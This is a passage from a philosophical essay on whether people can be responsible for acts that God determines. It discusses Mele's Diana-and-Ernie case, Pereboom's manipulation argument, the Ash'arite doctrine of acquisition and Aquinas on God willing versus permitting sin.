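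The philosopher Paul Helm replied in 2014 that the change was mostly in vocabulary. He relies mainly on Francis Turretin, a seventeenth-century theologian in Geneva, who denied that freedom consists in being indifferent between options. Turretin thought people are free when they act willingly and from rational judgment, and that the will follows the mind's final judgment about what to do. Helm considers this view already compatibilist. Muller answered that Turretin also thought people have a power to do the opposite, which has no real equivalent in Edwards.

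Much of the disagreement depends on what it means to keep such a power. If Turretin meant that a man would choose differently if he judged differently, Edwards could agree. If he meant that the man could choose differently while judging exactly the same, Edwards could not agree, but that meaning is hard to reconcile with a will that follows the mind's final judgment. Helm's reading therefore seems more natural for Turretin, though other Reformed writers may have thought differently.

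Calvin's distinction between necessity and compulsion doesn't settle it either. He says there that fallen people cannot help sinning, which leaves open whether someone who must commit some sin could have committed a different one. Edwards goes further and says that nobody could have chosen differently.

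## Whether it matters that a person did the determining

Edwards thought a bad will deserves blame wherever it came from. This view is hardest to accept when somebody planned the bad will. In 2006 the philosopher Alfred Mele published a story that has become the standard test of such cases. The man in it is sane, well informed and under no compulsion, so his only possible excuse is how he came to exist.

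### Diana and Ernie

In the story, a goddess named Diana knows the laws and present state of a deterministic universe, and she wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out which zygote, or fertilised egg, would grow into a man who would bring the event about, and she assembles it atom by atom inside a woman named Mary. Thirty years later the man, Ernie, thinks carefully, judges that the act Diana planned is the best thing to do, and does it. He meets every condition that Mele thinks a compatibilist should set for acting freely.

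Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, quotes the argument Mele builds on this story. Slightly shortened, it goes:

1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie is not free and is not responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal zygote does in a deterministic universe.
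3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

To support the second premise, Mele imagines another deterministic universe where the same zygote forms naturally and Ernie lives exactly the same life. Ernie has no say in either universe over what produced his zygote, the rest of the world at that time, or the laws of nature.

Mele does not endorse the argument. According to Cyr's *Natural Compatibilists Should Be Theological Compatibilists*, Mele is agnostic about compatibilism partly because he is agnostic about the first premise, that Ernie is not responsible.

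Diana closely resembles a God who determines everything, because she knows what her creature will do, wants him to do it, and makes him accordingly. God would have even more control. Diana's plan works only if events in the rest of the universe go as she expects for thirty years, while God makes the rest of the universe too. If theological determinism is true, everyone is in much the same position as Ernie, whereas other compatibilists can regard him as an oddity who will never exist.

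For this reason, Kearns's main objection to Mele's argument does not help theological determinists. Kearns asks what makes Ernie unfree. If he is unfree because earlier causes determined his acts, only people who already reject compatibilism will accept the first premise. If he is unfree because Diana manipulated him, people whom nobody manipulated may still be free, and the second premise fails. This objection may well protect someone who believes only in natural causes. But a God who determines everything both causes and plans people's acts, so if either the causing or the planning excuses Ernie, it would excuse everyone else too.

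### Accepting that Ernie is responsible

Derk Pereboom makes a similar argument in four steps. In each of his cases Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons, and each time he meets the usual compatibilist conditions. The cases differ only in what made him selfish:

- Neuroscientists manipulate his brain as he goes along.
- Neuroscientists program him at the start of his life and then leave him alone.
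- His family and community train him strictly when he is too young to resist.
- He has a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe.

Pereboom finds no difference between any case and the next that could affect blame. So if Plum is innocent when neuroscientists manipulate him, he is also innocent after a normal upbringing.

The philosopher Michael McKenna distinguishes "soft-line" replies to Pereboom's argument, which find a relevant difference between the manipulated person and an ordinary one, from "hard-line" replies, which accept that the manipulated person can be responsible. McKenna takes the hard line and reverses the argument. Compatibilists already think that Plum can be to blame after a normal upbringing, so if the cases have no relevant difference, he can also be to blame when neuroscientists program him.

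Hart (2019), in *Theological Determinism and the Goodness of God*, defends theological determinism but thinks this reply is too easy. For Hart, the question is whether it is more plausible to blame Plum in all four cases or in none, regardless of which end of the series a person starts from. Hart thinks most people would find it harder to blame him in all four, because they feel strongly that the programmed Plum is innocent and are only unsure about the normal one.

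Hart may understate the drawback of excusing Plum every time, which is that no murderer would ever have deserved blame if our universe turned out to be deterministic. Still, McKenna's reply shows only that compatibilists must blame the programmed Plum, without giving people a new reason to blame him.

### Whether the planner's purpose matters

One soft-line reply is that Ernie is unfree because Diana made him *in order to* get him to act as he did. Turner (2013) proposes such a condition in *Compatibilism and the Free Will Defense*. A person does not do something freely if someone else knowingly made it certain that they would do it, in order to get them to do it. Natural causes have no purposes, so actions they determine can still be free under this condition.

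This would let someone accept that nature can determine free acts but deny that God can. It would also restore a defence of God that compatibilists usually have to give up. If God determined everyone to do right because he wanted them to do right, they would not be free, so he could not get free people who never sin that way. On this view, Pharaoh was not free if God arranged his refusal because God wanted it, but he might have been free if the refusal was a side effect of something else God wanted, even though God determined it just as completely.

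Cyr argues that it is untenable to hold that people can be responsible for acts that nature determines but not for acts that God determines. He imagines Plum as a small boy who is tempted to snatch his sister's toy. The boy sees that this would upset her, wants to please their father, and leaves the toy alone. If this is the first act for which he is responsible, he is not responsible for anything that shaped his character before it. Compatibilists must therefore allow that people can be responsible for acting on a character they did not choose.

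Cyr then imagines that neuroscientists have programmed an exact copy of the boy. The copy has the same thoughts and as much control over what he does. Cyr sees no reason to hold one boy responsible and not the other, and their control does not differ later in life either. If people still feel that the programmed boy is less responsible, the feeling may be misleading. Cyr borrows a comparison from Carolina Sartorio, who notes that a member of a firing squad may feel less responsible because others are shooting too, although their presence does not make him less responsible.

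Turner could answer that freedom depends on more than control. He compares it to being a genuine dollar bill, which depends on a note's history as well as its present features, so even a perfect forgery is not genuine. But there is a good reason to care who printed a banknote, since money would soon be worthless if anyone could print it. It is much less clear why a planner's purpose should make someone unfree if it leaves that person's control unchanged. Pereboom also imagines replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that came together by chance, and Plum seems no more to blame. So Cyr seems right that a compatibilist who thinks nature can determine a free act should think God can too.

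The theological determinist Guillaume Bignon tries almost the opposite solution. He thinks people are responsible only for choices that flow from the character and desires God gave them, which would excuse Plum when neuroscientists interfere but not when God alone has shaped him. Hart objects that this makes an exception for God without explaining why. And if God determines everything, the neuroscientists are one of the means by which God gave Plum his character.

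### Baker's four conditions

Baker sets out conditions for a free act that make no distinction between God and nature as its cause. She thinks a person acts freely, and is responsible, if:

1. She wills the act, meaning that her desire to do it moves her to do it.
2. She wants to will it.
3. She wills it because she wants to will it.
4. She would still have willed it even if she had known where her wanting to will it came from.

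Baker's example is Bobby Frank Cherry, a white supremacist convicted for his part in the 1963 church bombing that killed four Black girls in Birmingham, Alabama. She supposes that Cherry wanted to be moved by his hatred and would have been just as proud of the bombing if he had known that his racist upbringing had caused it. She thinks he was obviously responsible. In her view, such a man is not a puppet, because the causes of his act worked through his own choices.

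The fourth condition is the one that bears on planning, and it could help Pharaoh. If he had learned that the Israelites' God wanted him to refuse so that God could display his power, he might have let the people go out of spite. If so, he fails the condition. That would not prove him innocent, since Baker claims only that meeting all four conditions is enough for responsibility, but her account would no longer show that he was to blame. However, a maker can ensure that this condition is met too. Diana could design Ernie to act in the same way even if he knew all about her. Someone who thought Ernie innocent before would be unlikely to blame him just because Diana had planned more thoroughly.

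### God as a novelist

McCann (2005), in *The Author of Sin?*, thinks God's way of determining acts is different in kind from nature's. He compares God to a novelist whose characters commit a crime. In his words, "she only makes them doing it", rather than inventing them first and then pushing them into it. God likewise creates people already acting, in a single act, and does nothing *to* them. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Creation and the Sovereignty of God*, which discusses a later book of McCann's, explains that he takes our acts of will to be part of the content of God's will, not effects of it.

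This does capture how people read fiction. Audiences blame Iago for his lies in *Othello*, and it would be silly to excuse him because Shakespeare wrote them. But they judge Iago within the play, where Shakespeare doesn't exist. In Exodus, God is also a character, who sends Pharaoh messages, rebukes him and punishes him. If Shakespeare came on stage to rebuke Iago, Iago could reasonably ask why Shakespeare had written him that way.

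McCann's point about pushing also fails to separate God from Diana. Mele observes that, strictly speaking, Diana does not manipulate Ernie, because he does not exist when she acts. She never pushes him either, yet many people still think he is not responsible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a more general objection. People worry about natural determinism because they cannot control the distant past, and they have no more control over God's will, so if this lack of control is a problem for natural determinism, it is also a problem for divine determinism.

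Some theologians go further and deny that God is a cause in the ordinary sense. Kathryn Tanner holds that nothing can hinder or divert what God wills, but that people can still have libertarian freedom, because God does not intervene in the world as one cause among others. Thomas Tracy replies that if God determines acts in a way that is nothing like any we know, we have no idea what it means to say that he determines them. If the way is somewhat like those we know, the arguments about Ernie apply.

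### Control and fairness

Katherin Rogers agrees with Cyr that either God's determining and nature's determining both remove responsibility or neither does, but she concludes that both do. In a 2012 article that Cyr quotes, she imagines a series of universes in which God makes you commit a murder, each time less directly. In the last one, he sets up a chain of causes and disappears. If you are innocent when God makes you do it directly, she thinks you are innocent in the last universe too, and she sees no relevant difference between that universe and a deterministic one in which God played no part.

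Cyr accepts the connection and reasons in the other direction, from the responsibility of ordinary people to that of people whom God controls. The argument alone cannot settle whether Cyr or Rogers is right. Rogers thinks it is more obvious that a controlled person is innocent than that a determined person can be guilty, so she puts the burden of proof on the compatibilist.

In *Can Libertarian Free Will be Reconciled with Divine Providence?*, Rogers (2025) compares the compatibilist's world to a puppet show in which God ultimately plays all the parts. She finds it puzzling that God could then hold people responsible for what he made them do. Her alternative comes from Anselm, an eleventh-century archbishop of Canterbury. In it, God gives a person two conflicting desires, and the person carries one through until it becomes an intention. God causes the person, the will and both desires, but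 not the choice between them.

Rogers also believes that God causes everything that exists, so she has to explain why he does not cause the choice. She compares the choice to one runner passing another. The passing is not something that exists in addition to the runners and their running, so God does not have to create it. This may be true, but it does not show that the choice is up to the person. If God fixed how fast both runners ran, he would also settle who passed whom. Rogers needs the further claim that nothing God causes settles which desire wins, and then she faces the usual question of why the result is not just chance.

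Swenson argues in *Moral Luck, Free Will Theodicies, and Theological Determinism* that theological compatibilism is unfair. If God determines that Ned chooses well and Nell chooses badly, it seems unfair to praise Ned and blame Nell. Compatibilists can answer that everyone's moral record depends partly on luck. Suppose someone offers Abe, Ben and Chase $10,000 each to commit a murder. Abe shoots his victim. Ben would very probably have shot his, but a truck blocks his view before he decides. Chase refuses because he was born with a better character. Abe seems the most to blame, though he did not control the truck or choose the character he was born with.

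Swenson thinks libertarians can solve this problem by supposing that everyone starts with the same expected desert, which is the credit or blame a person would earn on average if they faced the same choice many times. If it is harder for someone to do right, they get more credit for doing it and less blame for failing. Say that Abe is 50 per cent likely to refrain from murder and Chase is 90 per cent likely:

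- Abe: (0.5 × 25) + (0.5 × −25) = 0
- Chase: (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × −90) = 0

Abe's position was therefore no worse than Chase's until he chose to shoot. But if God has determined that Nell will tell a lie that earns her −5, her expected desert is −5 from the start, since she has no chance of earning any credit to balance it. A compatibilist might reply that, considering only her psychology and surroundings, Nell had some chance of telling the truth. Swenson answers that her position seems unfair again once we remember what God had decided.

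Swenson's solution has the odd consequence that Chase would deserve more than three times as much blame as Abe for the same murder, simply because Abe was more likely to commit it. Edwards thought it absurd that a stronger tendency to evil should reduce a person's guilt, and many people would agree with him about Abe. Someone who rejects the solution can still think Nell's treatment unfair, but then has to explain why bad luck excuses her but not Abe.

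### Giving up deserved blame

Pereboom accepts that God may determine everything and denies that anyone deserves blame in the basic sense, so the cases of Ernie and Nell are not a problem for him. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks this position, hard theological determinism, can preserve most of what matters in religion. On this view, acts are still good or bad. People can see that they have failed to live by their principles and feel guilty about it. They can forgive someone by deciding that what he did is no longer a reason to stay at odds with him. God can also command, judge, reward and punish people to form their characters.

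This resembles Augustine's defence of rebuke as medicine, without his further claim that sinners deserve it. Like that defence, it treats punishment as a way to form character, so it gives God no obvious reason to punish people who will never improve as a result. This makes the traditional doctrine of hell hard to keep. Pharaoh is also a difficult case, because God's rebukes could hardly reform him while God was hardening his heart.

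Critics doubt that people can really repent, or resolve to live differently, without believing that they deserve blame or have more control than Pereboom allows. This objection does not seem decisive, because a person can be appalled at what he has done and resolve to change, and his resolution can help change him even if God determined it. A bigger problem for believers is that their traditions teach that people are responsible for their sins, so most theological determinists have wanted to keep the idea that sinners deserve blame.

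### Hart's appeal to testimony

Patrick Todd has tried to make the manipulation argument harder to resist by weakening its premise. It requires only that the programmed Plum is *less* to blame than an ordinary murderer, not that he is innocent. Todd thinks that if a compatibilist admits this, the only plausible explanation is that determinism itself reduces blame, in which case it reduces everyone's.

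Hart replies that Todd has confused thinking Plum is less to blame with being less sure that he is to blame. Hart thinks the strangeness of the case makes us less sure, but that this uncertainty does not reduce Plum's guilt. He admits that if the cases do not differ in any relevant way, a compatibilist should, other things being equal, be just as unsure about Plum after a normal upbringing.

Hart thinks Calvinists have evidence besides intuition. They have reason to believe that the Bible is God's testimony, and the Bible treats people as responsible in everyday life. That testimony can settle a question that intuition leaves open.

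Even a believer who accepts God's testimony that Pharaoh is responsible might conclude either that people can be responsible for acts God determines or that God did not determine Pharaoh's refusal. Hart therefore also needs strong evidence that God determines everything. He believes the Bible provides it, but libertarian Christians interpret the Bible differently. The testimony also comes from the maker, whose own part in the wrong is in question. Believers have reasons to trust God's word about this, but a judge would not normally let a manufacturer decide whether its product was at fault.

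Hart's second reply does not depend on the Bible. He imagines scientists discovering that Diana, now dead, programmed every action of about a tenth of humanity through their own desires and personalities. A man named Algernon learns that he is one of them and decides that he can no longer be guilty of anything. He slaps his friend Jack and laughs at him for being angry with an innocent man. Hart expects readers to feel that Jack is right to be angry and that Algernon deserves a thrashing. If they do, excusing everyone whom somebody programmed is also counterintuitive.

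Algernon would also satisfy Baker's fourth condition, since he knows where his desires came from and is delighted with them. But Jack has reasons to hit back whether or not Algernon deserves it, because he has just been hurt and mocked and needs to make Algernon stop. Pereboom could allow Jack to protest and defend himself without supposing that Algernon deserves to suffer. The story makes it harder to be sure that programming excuses people, but it does not show that programmed people deserve blame.

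Someone without divine testimony is therefore in roughly the position Hart concedes, unsure whether anyone is to blame for an act that something else determined. So is a believer judging a creature the Bible doesn't cover, such as Ernie. Both can still restrain the creature, or correct it if correction works, since neither response requires that it deserve blame. But making it suffer only because it deserves to would take more confidence than these arguments justify.

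## Whose act it is when God creates the act: the Mu'tazilite and Ash'arite dispute

In Mele's story, Diana assembles one fertilised egg and then leaves Ernie alone for thirty years. Abu al-Hasan al-Ash'ari, a theologian from Basra in Iraq who died about 935, believed that God, unlike Diana, creates every human act directly, at the moment it happens. Pharaoh's refusal would then be God's creation as much as the hail was, and a judge would have to ask what makes it Pharaoh's act at all.

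Al-Ash'ari answered that God creates the act and the human being "acquires" it (*kasb* in Arabic). His main opponents, the Mu'tazilites, thought that an act belongs to whoever produces it, and that God would be unjust to punish people for acts he had produced himself.

### How the dispute began

The Qur'an teaches that God will judge people for what they do, but also that he guides some and leads others astray as he pleases. According to DHS Priory's *Divine and Created Power*, the early quarrel over such verses was partly political. The Umayyad caliphs, who ruled until 750, favoured the view that God determines everything, because it implied that he had decreed their rule. Their opponents included the Qadarites, who held that humans determine their own acts. The name is confusing because *qadar* first meant God's determination of events. At the other extreme, Jahm ibn Safwan compared man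 to a feather in the wind, as Al-Jubouri reports in *Human Acts in Islamic Philosophy*.

Al-Ash'ari later told a story mocking a Qadarite named Maymun. Maymun asks Shu'ayb to repay a debt, and Shu'ayb promises to pay if God wills. Maymun says that God wills it now, since God wills whatever he commands. Shu'ayb answers that if God had willed it, he could not have failed to pay. Maymun's view implies that people constantly defeat God's will, and Shu'ayb's implies that God wills people to break his own commands.

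A letter to the caliph 'Abd al-Malik, traditionally attributed to the preacher al-Hasan al-Basri, supports Maymun's position. According to Oasis' *Muslims and Free Will*, the letter argues that God would not command one thing and decree the opposite, so he cannot have decreed sins. Al-Hasan took the verses about God leading people astray to mean that he does this to those who have already chosen evil. Many Christians interpret the hardening of Pharaoh's heart the same way.

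### The argument from justice

The Mu'tazilites took over the Qadarite view and gave it a systematic defence. 'Abd al-Jabbar, who died in 1025, was one of their chief theologians. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. God is just, and justice means the same thing for God as it does for human beings.
2. It is unjust to punish people for what someone else made, or for failing to do what they could not do.
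3. God gives people commands and justly punishes those who disobey.
4. So people produce their own acts, and those who disobey could have obeyed.

Augustine's early rule about debts depends on much the same idea of fairness. Al-Jubba'i, who taught al-Ash'ari, added that a command to believe would be pointless if God did not give people the means to obey it.

The Mu'tazilites therefore held that God gives people a power to act. Thiele (2016), in *Conceptions of Self-Determination in Fourth/Tenth-Century Muslim Theology*, describes it as a power over alternatives, which exists before the act and lets a person do a thing, do the opposite, or do nothing. 'Abd al-Jabbar's school in Basra thought a person needed only this power to act. Motives make some acts more likely, but the school argued that a person who also needed a motive to act would not be acting independently. They even said that sleepers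 determine what they do.

Their critics asked why two contrary acts do not both happen at once if the same power is equally enough for either. Abu al-Husayn al-Basri, one of 'Abd al-Jabbar's students, thought this was a serious problem and concluded that a motive must settle which act occurs. A tailor without a needle still has the ability to sew, although he cannot actually sew anything. Similarly, a man with no motive to do something may still have the power to do it, and he will do it if his motives change. Abu al-Husayn said that even God has the power to do evil, but it is impossible that he ever will, because he has no motive for it.

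This closely resembles Edwards's distinction between natural and moral inability, and it has the same drawback for a libertarian. If motives determine what people do, and God gave people their motives, God could determine their acts without producing the acts himself. 'Abd al-Jabbar avoids this result, but he has more trouble explaining why someone does one thing rather than another.

### The three brothers

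Al-Ash'ari was a Mu'tazilite until he was about forty. According to tradition, he left after asking al-Jubba'i about three brothers who had died, one a believer, one an unbeliever and one a child. The University of Washington has a translation of the version by al-Subki, a fourteenth-century biographer, who mentions three persons but doesn't call them brothers.

Al-Jubba'i says that the believer has a high rank in paradise, the unbeliever has perished, and the child is safe. Al-Ash'ari asks whether the child could rise to the believer's rank. Al-Jubba'i says no, because the believer earned it by obedience. Al-Ash'ari replies that the child could complain that this was not his fault, since he would have obeyed too if God had let him live. Al-Jubba'i says God would answer that he knew the child would grow up to disobey and be punished, and so did what was best for him by letting him die young.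 Al-Ash'ari then supposes that the unbeliever asks why God, who knew his future too, did not do what was best for him as well, and al-Jubba'i has no answer.

The conversation may never have taken place. Gwynne's *Al-Jubba'i, al-Ash'ari and the Three Brothers* (1985) treats it as fiction, and the Turkish article *Why Did Ash'ari Leave Mu'tazila?* compares differing accounts of the break. Al-Ash'ari's books suggest that he changed his mind in stages, according to a history reproduced by Sacred Texts.

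The real al-Jubba'i might also have had a reply. DHS Priory reports that he thought God must do what is best for people in matters of religion, which meant giving them what they need in order to obey. He also thought that extra help could reduce a person's reward by making obedience less of a struggle. So he could have said that God had given the unbeliever everything he was owed, and that the child's early death was a favour. But the unbeliever, left to be damned, could still ask why God did this favour for the child and not for him.

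The unbeliever in the story complains against God but does not claim to be innocent. His complaint depends on God's knowledge of what the child would have done if he had lived, a kind of knowledge the Jesuits later called middle knowledge. Like Molina's God, al-Jubba'i's God needs a reason for helping one person and not another.

Al-Ash'ari held that God knows how people will turn out but owes nobody a reason for what he does. In a passage from his polemical book *Kitab al-Luma'*, printed in the San Diego Reader as *Is God free to inflict pain on infants in the next life?*, al-Ash'ari says God would be just even if he punished believers and let unbelievers into paradise. He says we know God will not do so only because God has told us and cannot lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arabic and Islamic Philosophy of Religion* explains that this view rests on the idea that the world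 is God's property and owners may treat their property as they like.

This silences the unbeliever, but only by treating whatever God does as just. It also makes desert unnecessary for punishment, since God could justly punish even the innocent. Al-Ash'ari still thought people really are responsible for their sins, and he needed the doctrine of acquisition to explain how.

### Acquisition step by step

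Al-Ash'ari started from God's power. He thought God would be weak if anything happened that God had not willed and created. In a creed translated by Sacred Texts, he cites the Qur'anic verse "God has created you and what ye do". The Mu'tazilites pointed out that Abraham says this to people who carve idols, so "what ye do" could mean the idols. The other side also cited the Qur'an. *Concerning Human Actions*, a Shi'i text, cites a verse saying that God made everything he created good, and concludes that God did not create wicked acts.

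*Kitab al-Luma'* also has an argument that does not rely on scripture. An unbeliever wants his unbelief to be good and true, but it is bad and false. So the unbeliever cannot be the one who gave it that character, and God must be. The argument assumes that a maker intends everything about what it makes. A bad carpenter can make a wobbly chair without wanting it to wobble, so the assumption seems false, at least for human makers.

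Al-Ash'ari then appeals to ordinary experience. A man with a fever trembles whether he wants to or not. When he walks across a room, he does not feel forced. Al-Ash'ari thinks God creates both movements, so the difference has to lie in something other than who produced them:

1. God creates the movement, whether it is a tremor or a step.
2. When the man trembles, he is powerless with respect to the tremor. When he walks, God creates in him a power for the step.
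3. This power begins with the step and lasts only an instant. It is a power for that step alone, so the man could not have stood still instead.
4. The step occurs "on account of" the created power, and this is what it means for the man to acquire it.
5. The man is responsible for the step, which he acquired, but not for the tremor.

Al-Ash'ari and the Mu'tazilites both spoke of human power, but they meant very different things by it.

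| | Mu'tazilites of Basra | Al-Ash'ari |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When does a person have the power? | Before the act | Only during the act |
| What is it a power for? | An act, its contrary, or not acting | One act |
| How long can it last? | Several instants | One instant |
| Who brings the act into existence? | The person | God |

The power's short duration fits a wider theory that al-Ash'ari's followers developed. They thought the world consists of atoms whose qualities last only an instant, so God has to keep recreating them. On this view, which philosophers call occasionalism, God is the only real cause. When fire touches cotton, God, not the fire, causes the burning, and people expect it because he habitually does so.

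Al-Baqillani, a leading Ash'arite who died in 1013, argued that we never observe fire causing anything, only one event following another. He added that a theory with one kind of cause is simpler than a theory with two. The fifteenth-century theologian al-Sanusi applied the same idea to everyday things, saying that food does not satisfy hunger and knives do not cut. On this view only God has causal power, so a person has no less power over his own acts than any other created thing has over its apparent effects.

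### Commands beyond capacity

If people have power only for what they actually do, nobody who disobeys had the power to obey. Al-Ash'ari accepts this, writing in *Kitab al-Luma'* that "if the unbeliever were capable of believing, he would believe." An imagined opponent then asks whether God has commanded the unbeliever to do something he cannot do.

Al-Ash'ari says that the question has two meanings. The answer is no if it means that the unbeliever suffers from some incapacity, as a paralysed man does, and yes if it means that he cannot believe because he is occupied with unbelief. Edwards's proud prisoner is in much the same position as this second unbeliever, since only his pride keeps him from walking through the open door.

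Edwards could add that the prisoner would come out if he wanted to. Al-Ash'ari can less easily say this, because on his theory wanting does not cause anything. He can say only that God habitually creates acts that match what people want, so if the unbeliever had wanted to believe, God would presumably have created belief in him. Whether this answer is enough depends on what the created power and the will add to an act that God creates. *Kitab al-Luma'* says little about this, and al-Ash'ari's followers spent centuries trying to explain it.

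### What the human power does

Scholars still disagree about al-Ash'ari's own view. Richard Frank thinks al-Ash'ari held that people have a real causal power, which God creates in them. Binyamin Abrahamov denies this. Taskin develops Abrahamov's case and argues that the only evidence for Frank's reading may be al-Ash'ari's statement that acts occur "on account of" the power. This is weak evidence, especially since al-Ash'ari says elsewhere that there is no agent except God.

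Al-Baqillani tried to give the power something to do without letting it create anything. According to Thiele, he first ruled out the idea that people acquire an act by willing it. Willing is itself an act that people acquire, so this leads to the kind of regress that Edwards later found in his opponents' view of freedom. Al-Baqillani spoke instead of the person's choice, and suggested three ways in which the created power makes a difference:

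- It puts the person in a real state of being powerful, which someone who trembles is not in.
- It relates the person to the act, much as knowledge relates a knower to what he knows, without producing the act.
- It gives the act an attribute, and God's commands, praise and blame apply to this attribute, not to the act's existence.

Being in a powerful state distinguishes a man walking from a man with a fever, but does not explain what connects the walker to this particular step. A relation like knowledge is also too weak, because knowing about a theft does not make it mine. The idea that the person gives the act an attribute is more promising. Later writers gave the example of slapping an orphan, where God creates the movement of the hand and the person makes it discipline or cruelty.

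This at least gives the person something to answer for. But al-Baqillani then has to explain where the cruelty comes from. If the person produces it, God has not created everything, and if God produces it along with the movement, the person again contributes nothing.

Al-Juwayni, who died in 1085, at first held that human power is related to an act but has no effect on it. In a later work he decided that a power with no effect is no power at all, and said that people's acts come from their own power. God creates that power, and it depends on further causes that lead back to God. This gives people a real part in what they do, but it is incompatible with strict occasionalism. It doesn't give them libertarian freedom, since the whole series of causes starts with God.

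His student al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, returned to the view that one act can depend on two powers in different ways, with God creating it and the human being acquiring it. He allowed humans some power, but added that next to God's it resembles impotence. In *The Revival of the Religious Sciences*, he places human beings between fire, which burns by pure compulsion, and God, who acts by pure choice, because humans are compelled to choose. The will follows once the mind judges an act good, and God creates both the judgment and the will. On this candid version of the Ash'arite position, people are blamed for choices they could not have avoided.

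Al-Maturidi, who died in Samarqand about 944, agreed with al-Ash'ari that God creates human acts but held that people still have a real choice. His followers distinguished two senses of "being able". One is having sound limbs and whatever else an act requires, which a person has before acting. The other is the power that comes with the act itself. They held that God commands only people who are able in the first sense, so he does not command anyone to do the impossible. They also tended to hold that the power a person uses to disobey could have been used to obey instead.

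Later Maturidis said that a person's turning towards one act rather than another is his own and that God does not create it. To keep the claim that God creates everything, they added that this turning is not strictly an existing thing. Rogers argues similarly when she compares a choice to one runner's passing another. The Maturidi view gives people much more that they can be blamed for than al-Ash'ari's does. But it seems odd to say that a choice real enough to deserve punishment is not real enough to need a creator.

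### Whether acquisition is only a word

Holtzman notes that the Ash'arites presented acquisition as a golden mean between free will and compulsion. Critics thought no such middle position existed. 'Abd al-Jabbar complained that nobody outside the school could understand the idea. Ibn Rushd, the twelfth-century philosopher known in Europe as Averroes, argued that if God creates both the act and the acquiring of it, the person is still compelled to acquire it. Acquisition became proverbial in Arabic for an idea too subtle to make sense.

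Al-Sanusi comes close to admitting the charge when he says that the created power has no effect on the act and only gives people a feeling of ease and freedom, although in reality they are under compulsion. If acquisition is only this feeling, a man who trembled but falsely felt in control would be as responsible as the man who walks.

The philosopher John Hare offers a more sympathetic reading. As Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command* explains it, God can create an act that a human being performs. God can create a walk without walking, just as he can create a colour without having that colour. This explains why the walk is the man's and not God's. But the tremor and the colour of his eyes are also the man's in this sense, and he is not to blame for either.

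Thiele offers a better defence. He thinks al-Ash'ari made responsibility depend on acting willingly. *Kitab al-Luma'* says that when a man knowingly does something he does not want to do, the reason is weakness or a failure to get what he wants. It describes a necessary act in similar terms, as one a person cannot escape however hard he tries. So people acquire, and are responsible for, the acts that agree with their will. Thiele compares this with John Locke's example of a man who willingly stays in a room, not knowing that the door is locked and he could not leave.

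This gives acquisition a clear meaning that Calvin would have recognised. But Locke's man stays because he wants to, and the lock makes no difference. If God creates the staying and the wanting separately, the man's wanting to stay is not why he stays. He is more like a man whose arm someone else swings just as he happens to want to hit someone. He may deserve blame for wanting to, but it is hard to see why he should be blamed for the blow.

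The Ash'arite can reply by appealing to occasionalism. If no created thing causes another, then "he struck because he wanted to" means only that blows regularly follow such wants. The swung arm is different because it would have moved whatever the man wanted. In ordinary action God creates the blow when the man wants to strike and doesn't create it otherwise, so the two go together as reliably as fire and burning. People who think all causation is just regular succession, as many followers of David Hume do, already accept this about every human act, so they can't object that the Ash'arite has left something out.

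With this addition, acquisition is about as good as any other theory of responsibility that allows blame without alternatives. It is not obviously better, because God also creates the wanting, whereas nobody arranges the regularities in a godless Humean world. Nor does it satisfy all Muslims. Abdalla (2024), in *Evil and responsibility in the Quran*, thinks the conflict between human freedom and divine determinism has no satisfactory solution, and suggests that theologians might accept the contradiction, which a judge who has to reach a verdict cannot do.

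This version of acquisition lets al-Ash'ari explain why Pharaoh's refusal is his own act even though God created it. Pharaoh didn't want to let the Israelites go, and nothing suggests that he would have refused if he had wanted to let them go. But God also created the unwillingness, so anyone who already thought that Ernie was innocent because of what Diana did has no reason to think Pharaoh is any guiltier.

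## Separating what the maker wills from what it permits

Al-Ash'ari said that God wills everything that happens, including sin. Christians found this harder to say because they read in the first letter to Timothy that God "will have all men to be saved", yet most of them also believed that God damns some people. So it seems that either God fails to get what he wants or, contrary to the letter, he does not want everyone to be saved.

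In al-Ash'ari's story, the creditor Maymun thought God wills whatever he commands, while the debtor Shu'ayb thought that whatever God wills happens. Many Christian theologians tried to reconcile these views by distinguishing two senses in which God wills something. They added that God does not will sin in either sense but only permits it, which could explain how a maker can foresee a wrong, let it happen and still be innocent.

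### Two ways of wanting something

In *Exposition of the Orthodox Faith*, the eighth-century monk John of Damascus took the sentence at face value. He wrote that God wants to save everyone because he made people to share in his goodness, but also wants sinners to be punished because he is just. John called the wish to save everyone God's antecedent will, which comes from God himself, and the will to punish sinners God's consequent will, which comes from what they do.

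In *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas lists this as one of three ways to read the sentence. The other two are that everyone who is saved is saved because God wants it, and that God wants to save some people of every kind, "Jews and Gentiles, great and small". To explain John's reading, Aquinas describes a just judge. Thinking of people simply as people, the judge wants them all to live. Once he considers that one of them is a murderer, he wants that man to hang. Aquinas thinks what we want after considering all the circumstances is what we want without qualification, and that the judge's wish for the murderer to live is more like a willingness. God's consequent will is always fulfilled, but his antecedent will may not be.

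The judge seems sincere because he had nothing to do with the murder. If he had arranged it, he would convince nobody by saying he would have preferred the murderer to live. So the comparison suits God only if God did not decide that people would sin. John could meet this condition, because he held that acts in our power lie outside providence and that wicked ones are a concession to free will. A theologian who thinks God determines everything can't meet it, because on that view God chose both the crime and the sentence.

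### Permitting a sin without willing it

Aquinas thought that nothing escapes God's government, so he could not put sin outside it as John had. He considers three attitudes God might have to a sin:

- God wills that it happen.
- God wills that it not happen.
- God wills to permit it.

Aquinas holds that God neither wills that sins happen nor wills that they not happen, but wills to permit them. If God willed, all things considered, that a particular sin not happen, it would not happen. But when a sin does happen, it doesn't follow that God wills it, since a person can fail to want something without wanting its opposite.

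Aquinas's reason for denying that God wills sin is less convincing. He thinks nobody wants evil for its own sake. A lion kills a stag for food, and in general we accept an evil only when it comes with a good we prefer to the one we lose. God can will punishment and natural decay in this way, but not sin, because sin is a turning away from God's own goodness, and God prefers nothing to that. But God's goodness loses nothing when Cain murders Abel. Only Cain's relation to it suffers, and Aquinas allows that God prefers some created goods to others. He needs a further reason why God could not prefer some other created good to Cain's obedience.

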